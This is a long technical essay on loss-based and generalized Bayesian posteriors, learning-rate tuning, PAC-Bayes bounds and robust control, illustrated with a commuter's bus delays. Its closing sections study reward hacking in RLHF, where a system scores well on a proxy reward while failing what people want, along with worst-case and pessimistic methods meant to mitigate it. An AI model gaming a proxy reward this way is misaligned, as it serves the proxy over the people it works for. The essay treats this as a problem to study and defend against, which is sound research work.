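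The median example satisfies the theorem's condition. If early buses count as negative delays, the integral of exp(−0.1 × |x − θ|) over all delays x is 20 for every candidate θ. Dividing by 20 gives a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at θ. The commuter's weights are therefore those of a Bayesian who assumes that delays follow this distribution and differ from the median by 10 minutes on average. She never assumed that and probably doesn't believe it. So the theorem shows when the weights could be somebody's beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are the commuter's.

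If the integral is the same finite number for every hypothesis, the update is Bayesian. McAlinn and Takanashi present the converse as true too, but an update may still be Bayesian when the integral fails this test. For example, with η at 1, the loss (x − θ)²/2 passes. Subtracting x²/2 from that loss makes the integral infinite but changes no posterior. Their theorem allows for this through c(x), so it is safer to use the theorem than the integral test.

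Some losses can't be matched by a Bayesian update, whatever c(x) is. Suppose the commuter applies the rule to her ways of getting to work. The bus loses her 20 minutes when it is late and none otherwise, the tram always loses her 5.5 minutes, and walking always loses her 9. With η at 0.1, every morning multiplies the odds of the tram against walking by 1.42, whether or not the bus is late. A belief can't change this way, because a person who knows that tomorrow's evidence will favour the tram whatever it turns out to be should favour the tram already. A Bayesian could match this update only if every outcome were 1.42 times as probable under "tram" as under "walking", but then the two sets of probabilities couldn't both sum to 1.

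The weights do make sense as a rule for how often to use each option. If she starts with equal weights and the bus is late on three of ten mornings, her weights become 0.37 for the bus, 0.61 for the tram and 0.02 for walking. But if she only wants to lose as few minutes as possible on that record, she should always take the tram. McAlinn and Takanashi point out that someone who ranks randomized rules by expected utility never needs to randomize. Spreading the weight is strictly better only if she also values staying close to her starting weights, which the KL penalty represents.

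### What a decision posterior gives up

In a decision posterior, the prior is a default rule, so arguments that treat it as a belief no longer apply. Updating in two steps gives the same posterior as updating once on all the data, but this ensures only that the order and grouping of the data don't matter, which is weaker than dynamic consistency.

The learning rate η also loses its natural value. An ordinary Bayesian has a reason to set η to 1 because probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the likelihood's scale, whereas a loss has whatever scale the analyst uses. If the commuter recorded her delays in seconds instead of minutes and left η at 0.1, every loss would be 60 times larger, and she would become practically certain that the median is 5 minutes.

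Using a loss also causes problems for Bayes factors, which compare two models by how probable each made the data, averaged over its prior. The nearest equivalent for a loss is the sum of prior weight × exp(−η × loss) over all candidates, which is 0.0009 in the median example. Programmers often subtract the smallest loss from every loss to avoid tiny numbers. That leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies the sum by about 446, to 0.39. An analyst who did this for only one of two models could reverse which one the comparison favors. Subtracting each model's own smallest loss doesn't help, because it removes the information about which model fits better. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing the models' forecasts of new data instead.

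This objection is weaker when both sides of the comparison use the same loss. Bissiri and colleagues computed what they call general Bayes factors for 15,608 genetic markers in 918 colon cancer patients, comparing whether or not each marker affects survival. Their loss used only the order of events, so they did not have to model how the risk of death changes over time. Any constant added to that loss cancels in the Bayes factor, but the factor still depends on η, which they set to 1 because the loss came from a partial likelihood.

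McAlinn and Takanashi seem to have the stronger argument about belief. It is reasonable to think that some update must exist, but that doesn't mean it can depend only on the loss and the prior. Suppose two commuters on different lines have the same prior over the median delay, and both see a 5-minute delay. One knows that delays on her line hardly vary, and the other knows that delays on hers vary by half an hour. The first has learned far more about the median, although the losses are identical. Only η can express this difference, so a commuter's odds on a 5-minute median are only as good as her choice of η. A single number can't express everything a person might know about how the data arise.

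Log loss passes the theorem's test automatically, but an ordinary Bayesian who knows that all her hypotheses are false still can't interpret her posterior as the probability that each is true. Bissiri and colleagues are at least explicit about what their posterior is for.

### The same penalty with the opposite sign

A KL penalty also appears in robust control, which the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into macroeconomics. Here a person has a model of what will happen but fears that it is wrong. She imagines an adversary who can replace her model with any other distribution, but who pays for moving away from it. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, state the criterion in terms of utility. In terms of loss, with λ for the strength of her fear, it sits next to the generalized posterior like this:

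To fit data, we choose the distribution q that minimizes the expected loss under q plus KL(q, prior) / η. The solution is q ∝ prior × exp(−η × loss).

To guard against error in the model, we let an adversary choose p to maximize [ expected loss under p − KL(p, model) / λ ]. The solution is p ∝ model × exp(+λ × loss).

The sign in the exponent changes because loss means something different in each case. In a generalized posterior, loss measures how badly each hypothesis fits the observed data, so hypotheses with higher loss should get less weight. The adversary assigns probability to outcomes that haven't happened yet, and loss measures how harmful they are, so a cautious planner shifts probability towards outcomes with higher loss.

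Suppose the bus is late 15 percent of the time under the commuter's model, which gives an expected loss of 3 minutes. With λ at 0.1, the adversary raises the late rate to 57 percent and the bus's penalized worst case is 6.7 minutes, so she takes the tram. With λ at 0.05, the late rate rises only to 32 percent and the worst case is 4.6 minutes, so she takes the bus. If she used the minus sign by mistake with λ at 0.1, she would lower the late rate to 2.3 percent and treat the bus as more reliable than it is under her model.

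A credal set lets the adversary choose any distribution inside it and none outside, whereas a KL penalty sets no fixed boundary but grows as the adversary moves farther from the reference model. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues combine the two. Their decision maker has a set of "structured" models, which she has substantive reasons to consider, and surrounds it with a "protective belt" of unstructured models, which get less attention the farther they are from the set. If the penalty for leaving the set is infinite, the criterion becomes the maximin rule over the set. Hansen and Sargent's *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020) also uses relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, to restrict the unstructured alternatives.

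The belt gives some protection when a credal set is too narrow. If the commuter's set runs from 10 to 20 percent, the bus's worst case is 4 minutes, and under maximin she takes the bus. If she adds the belt with λ at 0.1, the worst case rises to 8.2 minutes and she takes the tram. But she now has to decide how cautious to be, and neither the set nor the penalty determines that.

### Fear that depends on the record

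Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets past data set the level of fear. His agent has a prior over hypotheses and updates it by Bayes' rule. To evaluate an action, it calculates a penalized worst case around each hypothesis and averages these using the posterior weights. Its concern after t observations is

λ = (1 / (c × t)) × log( highest likelihood among a wide set of alternatives / highest likelihood among the agent's hypotheses )

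where c is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If the agent's best hypothesis explains the record about as well as anything could, λ falls towards zero and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. If something else would have explained the record much better, λ stays high.

Lanzani illustrates the need for this with a bet on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and not betting pays nothing. The agent considers only two hypotheses for the probability of heads, 0.9 and 0.4. The 0.4 hypothesis fits the flips better, so an ordinary Bayesian ends up always betting on tails and keeps losing an average of 0.2 per flip.

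Under Lanzani's rule, the log ratio per flip approaches the KL divergence of the better hypothesis from the truth, which is 0.081. In the penalized worst case, the agent eventually stays out if λ is above 0.405, which happens when c is below 0.2. With a larger c, it keeps losing. Even the cautious agent doesn't discover that betting on heads would earn 0.2 per flip, because neither hypothesis implies it.

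Lanzani proves that in a certain class of problems, some c makes the agent both safe and consistent. Safe means that its average payoff is, within any chosen margin, at least what it could guarantee whatever outcomes occurred. Consistent means that it does nearly as well as possible when one of its hypotheses is nearly right. The rate at which concern responds to misfit affects how a misspecified agent behaves in the long run. If the agent is too lenient and its behaviour settles down, it settles in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as an ordinary misspecified Bayesian might. If it is too demanding, it ends up planning for the worst case over a very wide set of distributions.

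The rule also reduces the effect of some familiar mistakes. For example, a worker may work too hard because she mistakes her average tax rate for her marginal rate. Her tax bills don't fit her model, so she becomes wary of relying on it and works less. Lanzani cites research by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40 percent of people held this mistaken belief but fewer acted on it. That fits his account, although people could fail to act on a belief for many other reasons.

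His guarantee requires the same hypothesis to fit best whatever the agent does. This excludes the monopolist whose best-fitting demand curve changes with the price she charges, and many other problems in which an agent's actions determine what it can learn. The right c also varies between problems. In the coin example, a designer would need to know how far the agent's hypotheses are from the truth to see that c must be below 0.2.

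## What do loss-based posteriors guarantee, and how is the learning rate chosen?

The learning rate η can determine whether a learner finds the best hypothesis in its class or favors much worse ones for a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* with a seemingly easy regression problem. Bayes' rule, which uses log loss with η = 1, did badly on it, and a smaller η fixed most of the problem.

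### How easy data mislead Bayes' rule

A longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), describes the main experiment in full. Each data point has an outcome and 50 predictors. For about half the points, picked by coin toss, the outcome and all the predictors are exactly zero. For the rest, the predictors are random, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The learner averages over 51 linear models, which use no predictors, the first one, the first two and so on up to all 50. The only false assumption in these models is that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The best-fitting hypothesis has the correct four coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of zero and 1/20. No other forecast has a smaller expected squared error.

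Until it has about 100 data points, the ordinary posterior has about three times the squared error of the best hypothesis, which it ought to find, and it favours models with many irrelevant predictors. It also overstates its own accuracy. It eventually recovers, but much later if the class has 100 predictors instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with unlimited predictors it would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved this for a more artificial classification problem. When every point has the same noise, Bayes' rule does very well, and extra predictors do no harm.

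The log-loss bound for mixtures still holds when this failure occurs. A mixture can even have a lower log loss than every hypothesis in it. For example, if a bus is late on half of all mornings and the commuter considers only late rates of 20, 35 and 80 percent, a mixture that predicts 50 percent has a lower expected log loss than any of the three.

| Forecast | Chance of a late bus | Average log loss |
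|---|---|---|
| 20% hypothesis | 0.20 | 0.916 |
| 80% hypothesis | 0.80 | 0.916 |
| 35% hypothesis | 0.35 | 0.740 |
| Equal mixture of 20% and 80% | 0.50 | 0.693 |

A mixture of the two worst hypotheses predicts better than the best single hypothesis. In this small class, both hypotheses in the mixture soon have little weight, because each falls about 0.18 further behind the 35 percent hypothesis every morning. The regression class contains far more bad hypotheses, so when new data count against some of them, others that happened to fit the earlier data replace them.

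The regression mixture gains its advantage at the easy points. Models with many predictors can fit past noise closely, so they underestimate how much there is. At an easy point every predictor is zero, so the models make nearly the same prediction and the mixture's variance is rightly small. Elsewhere their predictions differ, and the mixture's variance is larger. No single hypothesis can change its variance from point to point. Suppose the mixture's variance at the easy points is a tenth of the best hypothesis's 1/40. Its log loss is then lower by ½ × ln 10, or 1.15, at each of them. If its variance elsewhere is 1/40, this gain would offset a rise in squared error at the noisy points from 0.05 to nearly 0.11.

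Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the data came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the mixture would beat that hypothesis by K or more in total log loss with probability at most e^(−K). In one run, the mixture was more than 30 ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 data points, which had a probability of less than 1 in 10 trillion under the learner's own assumptions.

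A Bayesian could solve this problem by using a model in which the noise varies, and Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their design was "evilly chosen". But constant noise is a routine assumption, and a smaller failure remained when the easy points were only close to zero. Changing the prior did not reliably fix the problem. One standard alternative prior worked well until the researchers raised the share of easy points.

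### Why a smaller learning rate helps

Lowering η helps because, below a certain threshold, the generalized posterior is also the ordinary posterior of a different, realizable problem. To see this, let b be the best-fitting hypothesis, and for every other hypothesis h calculate

average over the true process of [ P(x | h) / P(x | b) ]^η

If this average is at most 1 for every h, multiplying the true distribution by the ratio inside the average for each h gives a new class of hypotheses. If a product's total probability is less than 1, the remainder goes to an extra outcome that never happens. The ratio for b is 1, so the new class contains the true distribution. Bayes' rule on the new class gives the same weights as the generalized posterior on the old one, so the theorems about realizable problems apply.

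For the 80 percent hypothesis about the bus, the average with η at 1 is 0.5 × 0.80/0.35 + 0.5 × 0.20/0.65 = 1.30, which is above the limit of 1. It falls below 1 when η is under about 0.36. The 20 percent hypothesis meets the condition even with η at 1. Bochkina notes that Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem on misspecified posteriors assumes a similar condition with η at 1, so theorems of that kind don't cover every simple class. With η at 0.36, the commuter needs nearly three times as many mornings to become as sure as she would with η at 1.

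She can't calculate the threshold, because it depends on the true late rate. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm looks for a suitable η in the data:

1. Choose a grid of values for η, from 1 downwards.
2. For each value, go through the data in order and compute the generalized posterior from the points so far.
3. Score the next point by the log loss of each hypothesis separately, averaged with the posterior weights.
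4. Add up the scores and pick the η with the smallest total.

Step 3 removes the reward for hypercompression. Scored this way, the equal mixture of 20 and 80 percent has a loss of 0.916 instead of 0.693 and no longer beats the 35 percent hypothesis. The usual Bayesian way to fit a parameter such as η scores the combined forecast instead. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried that, it gave values near 1 and did not fix the problem. Cross-validation also failed with log loss but worked with squared error.

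SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 in a version of the experiment with polynomial predictors and 100 points. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy as it did with constant noise. That is the best one could expect, since half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, SafeBayes usually did slightly worse than Bayes' rule. It did better in one such experiment because the true coefficients were much smaller than is typical under the prior.

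The theory behind SafeBayes is less complete. Grünwald proved in 2012 that, with the η that SafeBayes picks, the posterior averaged over all sample sizes concentrates on the best-fitting hypothesis. The proof requires that the prior put enough weight near that hypothesis and that the ratio between any two hypotheses' probabilities for an outcome stay below a fixed limit. Regression with normal noise breaks the second condition, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments. If only log loss matters, η should stay at 1, since the mixture was forecasting well by that measure. Grünwald and van Ommen say in the supplement to their 2017 paper that neither SafeBayes nor generalized updating can handle every kind of misspecification. The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence may be a poor one for the task, such as keeping absolute errors small.

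### A bound that needs no true hypothesis

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid the question of where the posterior settles. They limit how much worse a learner will do on new data than on the data it has already seen. The true risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a new data point, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the recorded ones. For any set of weights q over the hypotheses, take the weighted average of each. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the n data points are independent draws from one process, then with probability at least 1 − δ

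true risk of q ≤ empirical risk of q + √( [ KL(q, prior) + ln(2√n / δ) ] / (2n) )

The bound holds for every q at once, including one the analyst chose after seeing the data. David McAllester proved the first bounds of this form in the late 1990s, and this version includes a later improvement by Andreas Maurer.

Suppose the commuter has records of 1,000 independent mornings and a set of rules that predict from the weather whether her bus will be late. A rule's loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If she puts all her weight on a rule that had a prior weight of 1/148, the KL term is 5. With δ at 0.05, her margin is √((5 + 7.14)/2000), or about 0.08. If the rule was wrong on 20 percent of the recorded mornings, she can conclude that its long-run error rate is at most 28 percent. Bounds calculated this way are wrong for at most 1 data set in 20. Four times as many mornings would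 roughly halve the margin.

The proof shows why no rule has to be true. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, call the difference between its true and empirical risk the gap. Independence keeps the gap small, so that exp(2n × gap²) has an expected value of at most 2√n. Because the prior doesn't depend on the data, the same limit applies to the prior-weighted average over all hypotheses. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds 2√n/δ in at most a fraction δ of data sets. Finally, for any q,

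average of 2n × gap² under q ≤ KL(q, prior) + ln( average of exp(2n × gap²) under the prior )

and rearranging this gives the bound. The KL term is the price of choosing q after seeing the data.

Olivier Catoni proved a related bound in which the margin is (KL(q, prior) + ln(1/δ)) / (ηn) + η/8, for an η fixed in advance. The weights q that minimize this bound are the generalized posterior with learning rate η. In the commuter's example, an η of 0.25 would give a margin of about 0.06. Applying the bound in both directions shows that, with 95 percent probability, the generalized posterior's true risk is at most 0.13 above that of any rule with a prior weight of 1/148 or more.

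If every rule in her class is wrong 40 percent of the time, these bounds guarantee only that she will not be wrong much more often than that. They also require bounded losses, which rules out log loss, and they cover only the loss the analyst chose.

### When the posterior finds the best candidate

For losses in general, the target is the candidate with the smallest true risk. Syring and Martin (2022), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, give conditions under which a generalized posterior concentrates on it. Their central condition is close to the one for log loss above. For each rival candidate, the average of

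exp( −η × (loss of the rival − loss of the best candidate) )

has to be below 1, and further below for rivals farther away. When η is small, the average is roughly 1 minus η times the rival's extra risk, so any single rival usually passes. The difficulty is finding an η that works for all of them at once. The prior must also put enough weight near the target.

Whether such an η exists depends on how large the differences in loss can be. If the commuter estimates her median delay with absolute loss, the losses of two candidates differ by at most the distance between them. If she estimates the mean with squared loss, the difference grows with the delay, and if extreme delays are common enough, the average is infinite for some rivals, however small η is.

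Syring and Martin find that in typical problems a constant learning rate η works if it is small enough. How small depends on the unknown process that generates the data, so they suggest letting η shrink slowly as data accumulate, which barely slows the posterior's concentration. In harder problems η has to shrink faster. With a suitable η, the posterior can concentrate at the fastest rate any method can achieve, even without a full probability model.

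### Setting the learning rate for honest intervals

The learning rate also sets the width of the posterior around its target. With D and V now the curvature of the loss and the variance of its slope, a generalized posterior for one parameter has a large-sample variance of about 1/(ηnD), while the estimate itself has the sandwich variance V/(nD²). The two match when

η = D / V

Simon Lyddon, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker derived this rule in 2019 by matching the information in the posterior to that in a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate many times with random weights on the data.

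For the commuter's median delay, D is twice the density of delays at the median, and V is 1. If about 5 percent of delays fall within any one-minute window near the median, η should be 0.1 per minute. On a line where delays vary less, the density at the median is higher, so η is higher and she learns more from each morning. If she records her delays in seconds, the density and η both fall by a factor of 60, so her posterior doesn't change.

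When a model has several parameters, one η may not suit them all. Frazier and colleagues simulated a regression whose noise grew with two of the predictors. In that regression, V/D is 5/3 for the slope on each of those predictors and 1 for the intercept. The table shows the large-sample coverage that these ratios imply under different rules, taking the model's noise variance as known and the priors as flat.

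| How the analyst sets η | η | Coverage for each slope | Coverage for the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule or SafeBayes | 1 | 87% | 95% |
| Matching total information | 0.73 | 92% | 98% |
| Calibrating the slopes' intervals | 0.60 | 95% | 99% |

With flat priors, η affects only the posterior's width, and a narrower posterior scores better because hypotheses far from the estimate predict worse. SafeBayes therefore leaves η at 1 here. Lyddon and his co-authors match the total precision over all the parameters, which leaves the slopes' intervals too narrow and makes the intercept's interval too wide.

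The last row has the same aim as an earlier method by Syring and Martin, which targets coverage directly. An analyst draws new data sets from her own data with replacement, computes an interval from each, and counts how many contain her original estimate. If too few do, she lowers η and repeats. Frazier and colleagues note that this can take a lot of computation, and that with several parameters it gives exact coverage only if V is proportional to D. Otherwise, she can tune η to err on the side of caution.

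Pei-Shien Wu and Ryan Martin compared the main methods in 2023 on a range of misspecified models. In some examples every method did well, and in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. Syring and Martin's method tended to come closest to the stated coverage. Martin co-designed that method and coverage was the main measure, so this doesn't show that SafeBayes fails at its own task. The ratio D/V applies to a posterior that has already settled near its target. For the coefficients in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment it would give an η of 0.5, but with 100 points and 50 predictors an analyst can't estimate D and V well, and the ordinary posterior is far from the best hypothesis. It seems sensible to deal with finding the target before the width of the intervals.

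### Calibration without tuning

Frazier and colleagues avoid the choice of η by changing the loss. At the value with the smallest risk, the average slope of the loss should be zero apart from sampling error. They therefore score each candidate θ by how far the average slope m(θ) is from zero, relative to its estimated variance W(θ). For a single parameter, the new total loss is

½ × ln W(θ) + n × m(θ)² / (2 × W(θ))

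Near the minimum, m(θ) is about D times the distance from the estimate, so the posterior with η at 1 has the correct variance, about V/(nD²). A change of units cancels out because it scales the slope and its standard deviation equally. With several parameters, W is a matrix that corrects each direction separately. In the regression above, the intervals for the slopes and the intercept would all have close to 95 percent coverage in large samples.

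With this method, updating in one step and updating in two can give different posteriors, so it loses the property that singled out the exponential rule. Frazier and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because every existing method that calibrates the posterior has the same defect. Their theory requires a unique minimum and a fixed number of parameters, and they tested the method with up to 20 parameters. The slope of the loss is zero at peaks as well as valleys, so if the loss has several of each, the posterior could give weight to some of the worst candidates.

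In *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*, Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021) start instead from uncertainty about the data's distribution. In the simplest version, they draw random weights for the observations, find the candidate with the smallest weighted loss, and repeat. The resulting collection of best candidates is the posterior, and it needs no η. They also use its variance to set η for an ordinary loss-based posterior. The simplest version uses no prior knowledge, but an analyst can add some by including imaginary observations drawn from a prior guess at the distribution. They judge a posterior by whether its intervals have the stated coverage, and warn that an ordinary loss-based posterior may fail this test for individual parameters.

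### Posteriors that aim at the forecast

Good coverage of the best-fitting value is of little use if that value forecasts badly. For the bus that is late half the time, a well-calibrated posterior over rates of 20, 35 and 80 percent will still concentrate on 35 percent. In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025), Yann McLatchie and colleagues proposed a posterior that keeps the penalty for moving away from the prior but minimizes the loss of the hypotheses' combined forecast instead of the average of their individual losses.

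The best combined forecast for this bus is 50 percent. The commuter can reach it with equal weights on 20 and 80 percent, or with two thirds of the weight on 35 percent and one third on 80 percent. Her weights stay spread out however many mornings she records, and her log loss approaches 0.693, lower than any single hypothesis can achieve. If one hypothesis were true, the weights would settle on it. McLatchie and colleagues interpret the remaining spread as a measure of how badly the model is misspecified.

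SafeBayes does the opposite, since it is designed to avoid crediting hypotheses for a joint forecast. Which is better depends on how the learner will use the result. A commuter choosing between the bus and the tram needs the right probability of a late bus, so she should want the mixture. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the mixture had excellent log loss but poor squared error, so someone who needs accurate predictions of the outcome should minimize squared error directly. The commuter also can't use a predictive posterior's weights to identify the best hypothesis. The 35 percent hypothesis is the best of the three, yet the equal mixture of the other two gives it no weight.

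### Data that are dependent or chosen

Nearly all these results assume independent data from a process that stays the same. If the bus is late or punctual for whole weeks at a time, and the commuter's rule depends only on the week, her 1,000 mornings amount to 200 independent weeks, and the PAC-Bayes margin rises from 0.08 to 0.17. The methods for setting η can miss this dependence. If she treats each morning separately when estimating V for the late rate, she will get V equal to D and leave η at 1, but if she groups the mornings by week, V is five times D and η should be 0.2. Frazier and colleagues likewise advise using a variance estimate that allows for dependence, but she has to know, or find out, how long the dependence lasts. If the company changes the timetable, past losses may be a poor guide to future ones under any of these methods.

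One guarantee survives without any assumption about where the data come from. Grünwald and van Ommen trace the generalized posterior back to work by Vladimir Vovk in 1990 on prediction for arbitrary sequences. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and each round the learner draws one hypothesis at random from its current posterior and follows it, then for every hypothesis h

expected total loss ≤ total loss of h + ln(1 / prior weight of h) / η + ηn/8

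This extends the log-loss bound for mixtures to any bounded loss. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/148 over 1,000 rounds, the best η is 0.2, and the extra loss is at most 50, or 0.05 a round. The guarantee covers only the difference in total loss over the rounds that occurred, not future risk.

The guarantee also requires the learner to see what every hypothesis would have lost. A commuter who takes the tram may never learn whether the bus was late. If she chooses at random, she can estimate the missing losses by dividing each loss she observes by the probability of the action she took and counting the others as zero. These estimates are right on average but vary widely, especially for actions she rarely takes. With K actions and a well-chosen η, the limit on her expected extra loss over n rounds becomes √(2nK × ln K). For 148 actions over 1,000 rounds, that is about 1,216, more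 than the 1,000 she could lose at most. Over 100,000 rounds, the limit works out to about 0.12 per round.

The comparison is still with each fixed action on the rounds as they happened, so the bound doesn't cover cases where a driver would have behaved differently if she had always taken the bus.

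## Can worst-case reasoning protect values the learner cannot represent?

The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners assume a known reward function, so they cover cases where the learner can't fully describe the world, but not cases where it has misunderstood what a person wants. A designer could try to extend the bounds by treating the person's feedback as the reward, or by giving the learner a set of candidate utility functions and having it plan for the worst one.

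The theorems still apply when feedback is treated as the reward. If a customer rates every delivery, her assistant can observe the ratings, and a regret bound limits how far they fall short of what the true law guarantees. But the bound covers only the ratings, and she may well give a high rating to a carrier that sells her address without her ever finding out.

A standard assumption in reinforcement learning theory is that utility depends only on what the agent observes, as Kosoy (2023) notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. One workaround is to replace the utility of unobserved events with its average, given the observations. If the assistant thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a carrier secretly sells addresses, and the customer's utility is 1 if it doesn't and −1 if it does, the assistant would score each delivery at 0.8. Kosoy objects that such an average mixes different possible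 worlds, so a guarantee about the average need not hold in the world the customer lives in.

### Planning for the worst utility function

Suppose the assistant considers several utility functions and has four plans: use the fast carrier, use the cheap one, pick a compromise between them, or ask the customer first. The customer actually cares only about privacy.

| Plan | Speed | Cheapness | Privacy | Worst of speed and cheapness | Worst of all three |
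|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cheap | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Ask first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant considers only speed and cheapness, the maximin rule picks the middle plan, which is as bad for her privacy as the other two carriers' plans. A Bayesian that gave speed and cheapness even odds would also pick the middle plan, but would switch to the cheap plan once it was more than 60 percent sure that she cared about cheapness. The maximin assistant never becomes overconfident in this way, but it harms her privacy just as much.

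Worst-case reasoning avoids overconfidence by ignoring her record of 100 deliveries. The overconfidence returns if the designer lets the assistant drop candidates that fit the record badly. Suppose the assistant drops any candidate that makes her choices less than a millionth as likely as the best one does. With beta fixed at 1, her choices are 485 million times as likely under "wants cheapness" as under "wants speed", so the assistant would drop speed and choose the cheap plan.

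When the set includes privacy, the assistant asks, however unlikely the designer thought that candidate was. A Bayesian would ask only if it gave privacy a weight of more than 1/6 and was unsure between the other two. Worst-case reasoning therefore protects values that somebody has listed but given too little weight.

The designer could protect unlisted values by allowing every objective whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Any plan to act then has a worst case of −1, so the assistant asks, even if no one thought of privacy. But it would also ask before delivering to someone who did want the cheapest option, and it could never learn enough to stop asking. Widening the set extends the guarantee to more objectives but reduces what the assistant does on its own.

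Asking wins only because the designer has assumed that it has a payoff of 0 under every objective. If asking could also be worth −1, all four plans would tie and the rule would not favor any of them. Asking would still win if the delay reduced its payoff to −0.3, because the worst case for the other plans is −1. But if the package contains urgent medicine, waiting for an answer might be the worst plan.

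A designer could also treat only part of the objective as unknown. Suppose a share k of the customer's utility can be anything between −1 and 1, and the rest is speed or cheapness. Asking still has a value of 0, and the middle plan guarantees 0.2 × (1 − k) − k, so the assistant asks only if k is more than 1/6. To choose k, the designer has to judge how much the unknown part matters, but doesn't need to know what it is.

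### Comparing one utility with another

The maximin rule compares payoffs across columns of the table, so each column needs a zero and a unit. Here the designer gave "ask first" a payoff of zero in every column. Suppose the designer instead scores each plan on each objective by how far it falls short of the best plan for that objective, a form of regret. The middle plan falls short by 0.8 on speed, 0.8 on cheapness and 1 on privacy. Asking first falls short by 1 on speed, 1 on cheapness and 0 on privacy. The two plans now tie because each has a worst shortfall of 1.

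The assistant's choice then depends on the units. If the designer halves the unit for privacy, the assistant chooses the middle plan, and if the designer doubles it, the assistant asks. The customer's choices don't settle which unit is right, because each column is a separate guess about everything she wants, and she never chooses between guesses.

### All the rewards that resemble a proxy

Designers often train a system on a proxy, such as a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. The system can then score well on the proxy but badly on what people want, a failure called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward hacking as decision-making under a misspecified model.

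Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They measure the correlation on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as an existing system. To put the reward functions on a common scale, they give each one the same mean and standard deviation under that policy. Changing either value shifts or rescales all the reward functions together, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

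If the true reward is in the set, a new policy gains at least this much over the reference policy, in standard deviations:

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's.

Suppose an older assistant divided its orders equally among four carriers. Two are cheap and two are expensive, and one carrier in each pair sells addresses. The proxy is 1 for a cheap carrier and −1 for an expensive one, and r is 0.8. If the new assistant sends every order to one cheap carrier, P is 1 and D is 3, so its guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.41, or about −0.05. If it splits the orders evenly between the two cheap carriers, P and D are both 1 and its guaranteed gain is 0.8. It therefore splits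 the orders, although it has no concept of privacy. Half the orders still go to a carrier that sells addresses, so her privacy is no worse, and she pays less.

The set does not limit how bad an action may be if the reference policy never took it. The worst-case assistant would therefore refuse a fifth carrier that undercuts the rest by selling addresses, but it would also refuse an excellent new carrier.

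The protection depends on r, which nobody can measure because the true reward is hidden. This customer cares only about privacy, which is uncorrelated with price here, so her true reward is outside the set. Splitting the orders does her no harm, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. That makes the worst case easier to interpret, but if the designer leaves privacy off the list of features, her true reward is again outside the set.

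They report better worst-case rewards than an earlier method in five simulated environments. Their method also had higher average rewards, with less variation, over a large range of correlations. This second result is more informative because the method directly optimizes the worst case.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Another common precaution is to train several reward models and trust them less where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers the main ways of combining them:

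effective reward = −(1/λ) × ln( average of exp(−λ × reward) )

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the plain average, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst score. In between, it is roughly the average minus λ/2 times the variance, another rule in use. The same penalized worst case appears in robust control, but here it is applied to uncertainty about the reward.

Suppose the assistant gives cheapness a weight of 0.88 and speed a weight of 0.12, as it did after 100 deliveries with beta fitted. The cheap plan has an average reward of 0.76, but its effective reward is 0.43 when λ is 1 and about 0 when λ is 2. The middle plan is worth 0.2 in every case, so the assistant chooses it when λ is 2. But the assistant can't detect what the middle plan does to her privacy at any value of λ, because λ only penalizes disagreement between the candidates, and both give this plan the same mistaken score.

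*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalizes answers whose internal representations in the reward model are unusual compared with those of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. This could catch a shared mistake about an unfamiliar answer, but not if the representation omits whatever makes the answer bad.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) comes closest to proving that an agent can avoid harms nobody has described to it. The agent has a prior over models of the world, including how it gets reward, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a chosen share s of the posterior, such as 95 percent, and finds the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. It can also hand the decision to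 a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It does so when every option has a worst-case value of zero, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the pessimistic policy can guarantee.

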